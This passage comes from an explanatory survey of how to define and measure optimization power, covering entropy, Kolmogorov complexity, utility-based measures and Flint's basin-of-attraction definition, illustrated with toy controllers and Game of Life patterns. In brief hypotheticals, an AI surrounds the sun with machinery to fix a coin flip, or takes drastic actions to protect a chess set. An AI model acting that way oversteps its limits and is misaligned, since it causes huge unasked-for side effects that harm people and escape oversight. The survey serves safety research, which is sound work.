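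Some systems have the opposite problem, because their purpose is to produce variety. A good card-shuffling machine takes a new deck, always in the same order, and makes all 52! orders equally likely. This raises the entropy from 0 to about 226 bits, so the machine scores −226 bits even though it works perfectly. Ranking the individual orders wouldn't help, since the machine's owner doesn't prefer one order to another. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that some control problems call for more mixing, and mention the KL divergence between the actual distribution and a target as an alternative. If the target is a uniform distribution over all orders, the divergence falls from about 226 bits for the new deck to 0 for the shuffled deck, and the machine gets full credit. But someone then has to supply the target, and the main attraction of entropy reduction was that it didn't need one.

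### The shortest description of a state

Altair has suggested a measure that would need neither a ranking of states nor anyone's probabilities. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, and Altair regards this as a fact about the ice rather than about what anyone knows. On this view, a system is being optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling. Altair's *Draft* on detecting optimization covers the case where nobody has supplied a ranking.

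This measure doesn't require choosing a collection of runs, because even a single state has a description length. It also agrees with entropy when the outcomes come from a simple probability distribution, since the average length of their shortest descriptions is then about equal to the entropy.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) point out in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Between any two of the best languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a glass of water, but it can be much larger than the 4 bits at stake on the board. No program can compute the shortest length for every state, so in practice one can only find a short description and hope that there isn't a much shorter one. *K-complexity is silly; use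 cross-entropy instead* raises a different objection, that something can also be simple because many programs produce it, and the length of the shortest program doesn't reflect this.

A more basic problem is that good outcomes are not always simple. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely than others to have short descriptions, but only under certain circumstances. A working car is much easier to describe than a random arrangement of its atoms, but much harder to describe than a block of steel, so by this measure a factory that turns steel blocks into cars undoes optimization. The measure also ranks ten million identical bits far above a pleasant song of the same length.

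It also requires a boundary around the system. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, anyone with a description of the whole world now could compute its earlier state from the laws and the time elapsed. The description of the whole world can therefore hardly get shorter over time. Simplifying one part must add complexity elsewhere, as when water freezes and warms the air, so someone has to decide which part of the world to describe. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether an inequality like Touchette and Lloyd's holds for description length.

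## Measures that use the size of preferences

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a bad failure. If three outcomes are equally likely by default and a system gets the second best, it scores about 0.58 bits whether their utilities are 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair made a similar complaint about two systems that get equally good results and have equal default chances of doing better, although one missed far more valuable outcomes than the other.

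In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel therefore looked for a measure based on utilities. Their first attempt was the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with all utilities measured from the worst outcome. Changing the scale or zero point of the utilities doesn't change this share.

However, the measure fails in the case that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the other two make up all of it, and getting the second-best outcome scores 0 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or far worse. Getting the best outcome scores 0.93 bits when the second-best is nearly as good, but only 0.14 bits when it is far worse, which seems backwards.

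The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the score from 0.93 to 1.58 bits. Under MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, such an outcome pushes the score toward Yudkowsky's, not toward zero as they expected. But they were right that a measure shouldn't be so sensitive to an imaginary outcome.

### Finding a unit

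Suppose a measure uses only two numbers, the expected utility by default and the expected utility with the system present. Adding a constant to every utility must not change the score, so the score can depend only on the difference between the two numbers. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant must not change it either, so the score can depend only on the sign of that difference. The measure could show whether the system raised expected utility, but not by how much.

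*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proves a related result about the value that one thing adds to another. If that value scales with utility, it must be a constant multiple of the difference between two utilities. A measure that doesn't depend on the utility scale requires dividing that difference by another quantity in the same units.

Altair's 2012 measure divides by the expected utility itself:

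optimization power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

Altair wanted the measure's sign to show whether expected utility was rising or falling, and wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, since optimizers can use their gains to improve themselves. The plain rate of change fails the second requirement, because a constant rate gives only linear growth. Dividing the rate by expected utility fixes this but reverses the sign when expected utility is negative. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value, while admitting that this felt ad hoc.

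This measure requires utility to have a true zero. A system whose expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 an hour scores 0.1 per hour. Adding 90 to every utility changes none of the system's choices but lowers its score to about 0.01. Altair suggested that having no resources at all might be a natural zero, because a system without resources can't do anything. But utility can be high when resources are zero. For example, a charity that has spent all its money on its mission may have achieved a great deal.

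Commenters on both posts suggested dividing by a standard deviation instead. The score is then how many standard deviations a system raises expected utility above the default average. If the possible utilities are 3, 1 and 0, all equally likely by default, getting the best outcome scores 1.34. Doubling the utilities or adding 100 to each doesn't change the score.

Standard deviations don't add up as bits do, though. The robot that turned a 1-in-2,048 chance of a tidy room into a certainty scored 11 bits, or about 45 standard deviations. If it tidies two independent rooms of equal value, the bits double to 22, but the standard deviations rise only to about 64. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), suggests requiring a measure of optimization to add up over independent events, as Shannon's information does, but doesn't work out how.

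### Expected utility as code length

Wentworth found a different way to get from utilities to bits in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives common outcomes short descriptions and rare ones long descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the letter E. The best code for a probability distribution *q* spends log₂(1/*q*(*x*)) bits on outcome *x*. Wentworth chooses *q* so that better outcomes get shorter descriptions:

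*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of 2^*u* over all outcomes

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This *q* is not a forecast of what will happen. It is a way of writing the utilities as probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

bits for *x* = log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*)

and averaging over the outcomes that a system brings about gives

expected bits = log₂ *Z* − expected utility

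Since log₂ *Z* doesn't depend on what the system does, raising expected utility by 1 always shortens the expected description by 1 bit. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected code length are therefore the same problem. With utilities of 3, 1 and 0, *Z* is 8 + 2 + 1 = 11:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability under *q* | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 8/11 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 1 | 2/11 | 2.46 |
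| Worst | 0 | 1/11 | 3.46 |

A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 1 and uses 2.46 bits. A system that gets the best or worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 1.5 and uses 1.96 bits, so it does better by both standards. The derivation assumes that *Z* is finite, which always holds for a finite set of outcomes but can fail for an infinite one.

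The expected code length also equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their KL divergence from *q*. For the gamble, these are 1 bit and 0.96 bits. The KL term distinguishes the best outcome from the worst, which entropy reduction cannot do. Wentworth interprets a utility maximizer as "trying to make the world look like a particular model", and *q* is that model.

This interpretation is exact only when the system can't change the entropy. Making the outcomes follow *q* perfectly would bring the divergence to zero but leave 1.10 bits of entropy, whereas always getting the best outcome would bring the sum of entropy and divergence down to 0.46 bits. Wentworth solves this by redescribing the problem so that the entropy is fixed. For instance, if a system can set some quantity by flipping a coin or by rolling a die, we can suppose that both always happen and count both results as part of the outcome.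 The system chooses only which result to use, so the entropy is the same either way.

Ortega and Braun connected utility to information earlier, in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011). They started from a decision-maker's choice probabilities and required that only differences in utility matter, that gains add up, and that better events get more probability. It follows that a gain in utility is a constant times the logarithm of a probability. The constant converts between units of utility and units of information, and the requirements don't determine its size.

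Without that constant, Wentworth's equivalence can't supply a measure. Doubling the utilities to 6, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities under *q* to 64/69, 4/69 and 1/69. Moving from the middle outcome to the best now saves 4 bits instead of 2, although the preferences are the same. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that the extra bits one action has over another are just its extra expected utility. Wentworth had noted that each utility function has a family of equivalent models, one for each scale. These models all favor the same choices, so the equivalence still holds, but the number of bits is arbitrary.

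One commenter suggested that a system's behaviour could fix the scale. Many real systems choose by something like a *softmax* rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain. But *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that choices alone can't separate the size of the utilities from the system's sensitivity to them. Doubling the utilities and halving the sensitivity leaves every choice probability the same. The paper removes this ambiguity by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. One can then estimate the sensitivity if the system faces options with different expected utilities. For a measure of optimization, though, this would again make the unit depend on the most extreme outcomes, even if they never occur.

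### Six conditions that only expected utility can meet

*Optimisation Measures* sets out formally what a good measure would do. The measure takes three inputs, which are the default distribution, the distribution that the system achieves, and a utility function. The conditions are:

- *Continuity:* a small change in any input changes the score only slightly.
- *Scale:* multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
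- *Zero point:* adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the score.
- *No gain, no score:* a system that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
- *Monotonicity:* higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- *Averaging:* if a system mixes two distributions of outcomes, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

The averaging condition lets each outcome have its own score, just as entropy averages the information carried by individual outcomes. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it not just be expected utility under another name.

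MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is a rescaled expected utility, with the default set to zero. The proof fixes a default distribution and a utility function *u*, then works as follows:

1. By averaging, each outcome *x* has a score *f*(*x*), and the score of any distribution is the average of *f*. This makes *f* a utility function too.
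2. By monotonicity, *f* ranks every gamble in the same order as *u*.
3. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result about choices under risk, implies that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in scale and zero point. So *f*(*x*) = *a* × *u*(*x*) + *b*, with *a* positive.
4. The average of *f* under the default has to be 0, which determines *b*.

The score is therefore *a* times the gain in expected utility. By the scale condition, *a* must halve when the utilities double, so multiplying by *a* is the same as dividing by some unit of utility. This unit can be the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, or the standard deviation of utility if the default leaves the utility uncertain. The post's example uses the gap between two fixed outcomes, which works only for utility functions that rank the first above the second.

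No measure can meet the conditions for a system that is indifferent between all outcomes. The scale condition keeps the score the same as the differences in utility shrink, but the score has to jump to 0 when they vanish.

The six formal conditions are compatible with each other, despite the word "Impossibility" in the post's title. They conflict with the informal seventh condition. A cleverly chosen unit might still produce an interesting measure, and the post describes its result as only "moderately strong evidence" against such a measure existing. But the theorem greatly limits the possibilities, because anything new would have to come from the choice of unit.

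Each earlier proposal breaks at least one condition:

| Measure | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | Continuity; no gain, no score; monotonicity |
| Share of default utility above the worst outcome | Continuity; no gain, no score; monotonicity |
| Altair's rate, adapted to compare two distributions | Zero point |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | Scale |

The post gives a counterexample to Yudkowsky's measure with three outcomes worth 4, 3 and 0, all equally likely by default. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A system that gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability scores higher, at 0.79 bits, but its expected utility is only 2, which is lower than the 2.33 expected if it had done nothing.

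### Crediting the smallest shift that would have done as well

Something has to go, and Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. Garrabrant's proposal starts with a measure of *disturbance*, meaning how far a system shifts the outcomes away from the default, whatever its goals. It then credits the system with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

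credit = the smallest KL divergence from the default among all distributions at least as good as the one achieved

Suppose there are two equally good outcomes, each with a default probability of 1/4, and a bad outcome with a probability of 1/2. A system that forces one of the good outcomes raises its probability from 1/4 to 1, a shift of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A system that brought about either good outcome with equal probability would do just as well, but it would only double the probability of each, a shift of 1 bit. The first system therefore gets credit for only 1 bit, because the other bit went into choosing between equally good outcomes.

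(*Optimisation Measures* writes the divergence in the opposite order, but forcing an outcome would then count as an infinite disturbance.)

Yudkowsky's measure also gives 1 bit here, because the default chance of a good outcome is 1/2. The two measures always agree when a system is certain to get one of the best outcomes, but they can differ otherwise. In the post's counterexample, Garrabrant's measure gives only 0.12 bits to the system that always gets the middle outcome. This is because the distribution closest to the default with an expected utility of 3 gives the best outcome about 48% of the time, the middle one 36% and the worst 16%, which is not very far from the default.

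The gamble between the best and worst outcomes does worse than the default, so it needs a negative score. For accidental damage, the post uses the smallest shift that would bring expected utility back to its default level. This gives −0.02 bits here, so the measure ranks the two systems correctly. For deliberate damage, the post suggests the smallest shift from the default that would do at least as badly. A controller that always takes the token to the one square farthest from the flag would then score −4 bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives it 0.

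A measure that isn't an average over outcomes doesn't give individual outcomes scores. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. A system that always gets the good one scores 1 bit, but one that gets it three quarters of the time scores only 0.19 bits, even though its gain in expected utility is half as large. A tester therefore has to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes first, and can't score each run and take the average.

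The measure is also sensitive to near ties. If the outcome the first system forced were even slightly better than the other good one, no other distribution would do as well, and the system would score the full 2 bits. *Optimisation Measures* says that Garrabrant's measure meets the other five conditions. However, with the order of divergence that gives finite scores here, this jump breaks continuity.

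Comparing the disturbance an AI causes with the credit it earns could help a safety team find side effects that optimization power leaves out. In the earlier example, an AI surrounds the sun with machinery to make sure that a coin doesn't land heads. If the outcomes include what happens to the sun, the AI causes an enormous disturbance but still earns only about 1 bit of credit.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had briefly suggested another way to use utilities: rate a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. In the post's counterexample, suppose there are four equally weighted plans: get the best, middle or worst outcome for certain, or take the gamble. The plan that gets the middle outcome is in the top half, so it scores 1 bit, while the gamble scores 0.42. This is the right order, and changing the units of utility doesn't affect the scores.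 But someone has to decide which plans to count and how much weight to give each one. Adding a thousand hopeless plans, for example, would raise the score of every sensible plan.

### Whether optimization needs utilities at all

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned two of the conditions, "no gain, no score" and "monotonicity". Suppose someone who wants to maximize their income can either get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. By monotonicity, getting the job takes more optimization power, although the robbery may be much harder. The commenter asked whether optimization power should measure how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is.

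One of the post's two authors agreed that this was reasonable, but suggested that we might want to credit only useful optimization. If the robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it, their success may not be very impressive. The author added that a desirable result is some evidence of how many options a system had, since systems generally look for good results rather than difficult ones. This evidence is weak when some goals are much easier than others. Another commenter imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other an impossible one. A measure based on results will probably rank the first agent higher, so it can't be a measure of ability alone.

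Altair came to think that utilities don't belong in a definition of optimization. On this view, optimization is a system's state moving up an ordering, and utilities are necessary only for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results, where a ranking is not always enough. Neither gradient descent nor natural selection has to make such choices. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, follows the slope downhill, and natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out. Dovetail's page *Optimization* similarly lists expected utility as a measure only for systems that contain an optimizer.

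Altair works with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so there is nothing to average. But a tester who runs an AI system many times and gets varying results has to compare distributions of outcomes, whether or not the system itself does. A safety team deciding which of two systems did better will therefore often need utilities, even though a definition of optimization may not.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped work on the question after the 2023 post, and more recent proposals have mostly addressed a different one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, still requires that changing the utility function's scale or zero point leave the score unchanged, but it scores how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour rather than how much utility the system gains.

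Other proposals don't use the size of preferences. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures how much shorter the shortest description of a system's output is with a regulator than without one. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence as making rare but valid outcomes more likely than they would be if the world were left to itself. This definition still requires someone to decide which outcomes are valid, but not how good each one is.

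*Measuring Intelligence and Reverse Engineering Goals* objects to scoring every agent with one fixed utility function. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips would score badly on a function that counts staples, but that would not make it stupid. The post suggests measuring how well an agent achieves *convergent instrumental goals*, such as acquiring energy, which help with almost any final goal. An AI that surrounded the sun with machinery would score highly whatever it wanted the energy for, so a safety team could use the measure without knowing the system's goal. But the measure would underrate systems with unusual goals. For example, an agent that wanted only to die as soon as possible would score badly even if it succeeded immediately.

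## Reaching a target despite disturbances

The measures so far compare a system's results with something else, usually a default. Flint instead proposes disturbing the system and checking whether it still ends up in the same place. *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of configurations (the *target set*) from anywhere in a larger set (the *basin of attraction*), and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A *perturbation* is a change made to the system while it is running.

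The system includes everything involved. Flint imagines a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If nobody interferes, the builders build a house. If someone removes a wall, they put it back. The basin is every arrangement with able builders and usable materials, and the target set is every arrangement with a house that matches the blueprint.

Flint doesn't divide the chamber into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes, because some systems have no such division. A tree can regrow from its stump, but no one part of it optimizes the rest. Even its DNA doesn't, because every cell has a copy and the DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery. So Flint's definition doesn't require working out what the world would be like without the optimizer, which Altair found hard to specify for evolution or a forest fire.

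### Overwriting the answer

Flint's simplest example is an eight-line program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate *x* and tries to minimize (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. At each step it computes the slope of this function, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the estimate:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. Near √2, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. The program stops when the slope is almost zero, after more than a thousand steps.

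Suppose someone uses a debugger to change the estimate from 1.3 to 5 during the run. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and later steps bring it down to √2. The run may take longer, but the answer is the same to within about a billionth. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

However, the basin is smaller than the full set of numbers that the computer can store, which is what Flint took it to be. Estimates between 0 and about 15.9 lead to √2, but those between −15.9 and 0 lead to −√2. An estimate of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step lands farther from zero than the last, and the estimate grows without limit. The program still fits the definition, since its basin is far larger than its single target. But if Flint could misjudge the basin of an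 eight-line program, a safety team can't assume that it knows the basin of a neural network.

Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system. If someone moves one ball a few inches, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite isn't one either, since after a push it stays in its new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. (Flint later lists a satellite among systems that settle into a repeating loop, which contradicts this.)

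Whether the satellite is an optimizing system depends on the target. One reader of the essay pointed out that atmospheric drag gradually brings satellites down, so from a wide range of orbits they end up as scorched junk on the ground. If that is the target, the satellite is an optimizing system. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course is also an optimizing system, with its original orbit as the target and drag as one of the perturbations it overcomes.

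### A ball, a valley and a robot

A ball placed anywhere in a smooth valley rolls to the bottom, even if someone moves it on the way. Flint counts this as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom changes neither the target nor the places where the ball can start. But if someone builds a barrier halfway down the slope, the ball on its own stops there, whereas a capable robot lifts it over. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and regards the system with the robot as the stronger optimizer because it survives more kinds of disturbance.

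Yudkowsky's measure gives the robot 0 bits in an undisturbed valley, because the ball would have reached the bottom anyway. If barriers would stop the ball one time in eight, a robot that always succeeds scores log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. As long as barriers are rare, the score stays low no matter how many kinds the robot could handle. The two approaches can also differ in the other direction. A lottery win scores high on Yudkowsky's measure because it is very improbable, but nothing would bring it about again if someone reran the draw.

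Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can survive and how large they can be. A self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone scrambles its memory. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, but a tree doesn't. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target that it pursues just as robustly. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change would make the ball roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

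The three controllers on the 4-by-4 board make the same moves, but they differ in what we must change to retarget them. Suppose the flag is in the top left corner and we want the token to go to the opposite corner instead. For the planner, we need only move the flag on its stored map. For the table, we have to change at least seven of the 16 entries. The table contains no moves down or right, a path between the corners needs three of each, and the entry for the new corner has to become "stay". For the rule, we can repaint the board and leave the rule itself unchanged. A reader similarly noted that one can retarget a thermostat by turning the dial or by tampering with the sensor.

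A system that is easy to retarget is also easy to retarget by accident. For example, one reversed sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, which would be worse than having no robot.

### Adding a wall to the board

If someone shoves the token to another square, all three controllers still bring it to the flag. We already knew this because a shove only moves the token to another of the 16 starting squares, and each controller succeeds from all of them. A review posted under *The ground of optimization* argues that the definition's requirement to survive perturbations is redundant in general, because a system that remains inside its basin after a perturbation must still reach the target.

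Another kind of disturbance is a wall between the flag and the square below it, where a move into the wall has no effect. From the three other squares in the flag's column, the table and the rule keep pushing the token up against the wall forever. The planner moves the token right, up and left around the wall if it observes the wall and adds it to its map. With an out-of-date map, it would get stuck in the same places as the table and the rule.

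The table below shows how many of the 16 starts lead to the flag after each change, for a planner that keeps its map up to date.

| Change to the board | Look-up table | Red-following rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shoves the token | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Wall between the flag and the square below it | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Wall between the flag and the square to its right | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Flag and paint both move to the opposite corner | 0 | 16 | 16 |
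| Only the paint moves to the opposite corner | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The results depend heavily on which changes the tester tries. A single wall can stand in 24 places, and in nine of them it makes no difference to the table or the rule, because neither ever sends the token through those places. Averaged over all 24 places, the table and the rule fail from only two of the 16 starts. A tester who tried only a few walls could easily conclude that the table and the rule were as robust as the planner, or far less robust.

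The review's point still applies if we count the wall as part of the configuration. With 16 squares and 25 possibilities for the wall, including no wall, there are 400 configurations. The planner reaches the flag from all 400, while the table and the rule reach it from 352. Robustness is then the size of the basin, but we have to decide which features of the world to include. The count also measures only behaviour, since a table with 400 entries would do as well as the planner.

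The planner doesn't do better than the table on every test. Changing one of the table's entries to "stay" makes the token fail to reach the flag from as few as one start and at most 12. Reversing the planner's scoring, so that it avoids the flag, makes the token fail from all 16 starts.

The review's main complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer many different worlds toward a goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint's definition also covers systems that can't do this, so a theory of "optimization risks" based on it would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI. These risks do call for very different responses. But a safety team could partly address the complaint by testing an AI system in worlds it hasn't seen, as with the wall. The definition allows such tests but doesn't require them.

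### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system, even though the cap in Filan's example looks like an optimizer if we only compare the bottle with and without it. First, the basin and the target set both consist of the arrangements with all the water inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Second, a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

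A reader objected that Flint had simply chosen that basin. We could equally start from every arrangement of the water, inside or outside, and ask whether the water tends to end up inside. It doesn't with an ordinary cap, but if the cap let molecules in and not out, all the water in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle, and the system would qualify. This test is better because its result depends on how the water behaves. It also shows that Flint's second reason is enough on its own.

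The first reason also excludes some systems that ought to count. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring once anything disturbs the pieces. Its target set is identical to its basin, so it fails the definition, although it might do drastic things to protect the chess set. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, that is dedicated to staying on its bottle. The commenter suggested that it differs from an ordinary cap because it succeeds in a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. That seems right, but it requires a way to count circumstances, and another commenter noted that there are plenty in which a boulder does better than a person.

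Filan's other case is harder to exclude. If Filan's liver stopped working, Filan couldn't earn money, so the liver makes Filan's bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be. Yudkowsky's requirement of a shorter description excludes the cap because we can describe the cap as a rigid object of a certain shape, but the liver is too complicated for such a simple description. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the bank balance.

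Flint replies that the question has no answer. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to making money. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but asking whether it does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Filan answered that a liver clearly does optimize some things, such as the stability of the body's chemistry, and that the question was only whether it optimizes income. Disturbing one quantity at a time can help answer this. The liver removes toxins that enter the blood, but it does nothing to restore a person's income after a pay cut, even though the person may look for another job. This supports Filan's view that the question has an answer and that the liver does not optimize income.

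Safety teams often need to know whether the AI or the people using it are doing the steering, so not separating the optimizer from its surroundings is a serious drawback. Altair's *Draft* suggests locating an optimizer by changing different regions of a system. If optimization stops when we change one region but continues when we change others, the optimizer is probably in that region. Evolution has no such location, because if someone destroyed all life in any one square mile, life from elsewhere would fill it again.

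This method has trouble with the liver, since removing it would stop the person from earning money. It could also miss an AI that runs on many servers and keeps working when any one of them fails. Changing an empty region might also create something, such as an asteroid, that destroys the optimizer. Altair acknowledges this last problem and suggests that changing one small piece at a time would make it rarer.

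### How much smaller the target has to be

The essay states its definition in three ways that are not equivalent. Its opening summary requires a physically closed system that contains both the optimizer and what it optimizes. A later version refers only to "some part of the universe". Both require a small target set, but the third, formal version requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. A controller that moved the token off one particular square and otherwise left it alone would satisfy the formal version, because its basin would have 16 squares and its target set 15.

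All three versions also describe movement toward the target without requiring the system to reach it. Flint applies the definition to a person who wants a high bank balance, where no balance is the end point. The review suggests replacing the target set with a utility function, so that states can be better or worse rather than only inside or outside the set.

One could report the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's size instead of setting a threshold. On the board this is 16 to 1, or 4 bits, which is also Yudkowsky's score if each square is equally likely by default. But the ratio depends on what the configuration includes. If we attach ten switches to the board and the controller always turns them all off, the basin has 1,024 times as many configurations. The ratio then rises to 14 bits if the target set requires the switches to be off, and stays at 4 bits if it doesn't. A preference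 ordering would determine whether the switches matter, but Flint's definition doesn't include one.

The size of the target relative to the basin also depends on the level of description. A metal bar that is hot at one end gradually reaches an even temperature. An even profile is a tiny target among the possible temperature profiles. But nearly all possible arrangements of the bar's atoms and their motions correspond to an almost even temperature, so at that level the target is most of the basin. Flint uses this second way of counting to argue that the universe, which tends toward disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

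### Solvers that answer in one step

The square-root program improves its estimate step by step, but some solvers don't. To find the lowest point of (*x* − 3)², a program could work out that the slope is 2(*x* − 3), set this to zero and solve for *x* = 3. This program also solves an optimization problem, but it has no running estimate to overwrite and no sequence of states that gets closer to the target.

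One commenter defended Flint's definition by applying it to the computer's memory. Before the program runs, the place where it will store the answer could contain anything, and afterwards it contains 3. The basin is therefore every possible content of that place, and the target is 3. However, this reasoning also applies to any other program with a fixed output, including one that writes 3 without solving anything. The commenter accepted that consequence, but it means the definition doesn't distinguish the two programs as it was supposed to.

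Including the problem in the configuration better separates the solver from the program that always writes 3. The target set is then every state in which the stored answer is correct for the stored problem. If someone changes the problem to (*x* − 8)² and each program runs again, the solver reaches the target set and the other program doesn't. The verdict still depends on running the solver repeatedly, because if it runs only once and someone then overwrites its answer with a wrong one, the answer stays wrong.

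Search alone does not make a system robust. Suppose a planner searches for the best route once, before moving, and then follows it without looking at the board again. It reaches the flag from every starting position if nothing disturbs the token, but a single shove can make it miss. The look-up table never searches, but it recovers from any shove because each move depends on the token's current position.

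### Counting perturbations in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is convenient for testing these ideas because everything in it is made of the same simple parts. Each cell of an endless grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A *block*, four live cells in a square, never changes. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. A *glider gun* sends out gliders forever.

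*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) uses this setting to make Flint's terms precise. A pattern is *robust* for a property within a set of surroundings if the board eventually has that property when we place the pattern in any of those surroundings and run the game. The basin of attraction is the largest set of surroundings for which this is true. The surroundings can include disturbances, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after 50 steps, so nobody has to change the board while the game runs.

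The post compares a block to the bottle cap and a glider to the satellite, and counts neither as an optimizing system. Its counterpart to the ball in the valley is an *eater*, a pattern that can absorb incoming gliders and return to its original form. A glider gun is retargetable because rotating it makes it fire into another quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a computer is also retargetable, because changing its input changes its result. But other patterns on the board could change that input too, so the post suggests that retargetability and robustness may conflict. It considers candidate ways to measure the sizes of the sets involved, but finds none clearly correct.

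Altair's *Draft* proposes an experiment that starts with a glider gun on an otherwise empty board and ranks states by how many gliders they contain. For each cell, the experimenter flips that cell alone, runs the Game of Life for 1,000 steps and records how many gliders were lost because of the flip. A plot then shows how many flips caused each size of loss. Altair expected most flips to eliminate either no gliders or nearly all of them, but hadn't run the experiment.

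Even with such a plot, it isn't obvious how to reduce robustness to one number. Some changes, like flipping the sign of a robot's goal, ruin the result, while others, like moving a particle on the other side of the world, almost never matter. Altair prefers to assign a probability to each possible disturbance and look at the spread of results, including the average. The look-up table's 14 successful starts out of 16 are an average of this kind, with every wall equally likely. Someone has to supply these probabilities, as with Yudkowsky's default distribution.

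Other researchers have run similar tests on simpler patterns. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* lists how a glider reacts to every possible perturbation from the cells immediately around it. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed many self-maintaining patterns, scored their recovery in several ways and found that resilience was rare.

*Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) has the closest count to Altair's, based on flipping single cells in and around nine common patterns. A block repairs itself if any one of its cells dies, but any of 28 flips of nearby empty cells prevents it from returning to a block. The number is 32 for a glider, averaged over the shapes it passes through as it moves, and 52 for a *pond*, a ring of eight cells. These counts don't show that a block is the best optimizer of the three, because larger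 patterns have more nearby cells to flip. Dividing by the number of cells tested wouldn't help much, since a distant flip dies out at once, so testing more of the empty board would make any pattern look more robust.

Twelve of the 28 flips turn the block into another small stable pattern, so if the target is for something stable to survive, the block recovers from those too. Very little survives repeated flips in the long run. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas traced the patterns that a block can turn into under repeated flips, on boards of up to 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges join, and found none that could survive forever. The empty board, by contrast, recovers from any single flip, because a lone live cell dies at the next step.

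## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

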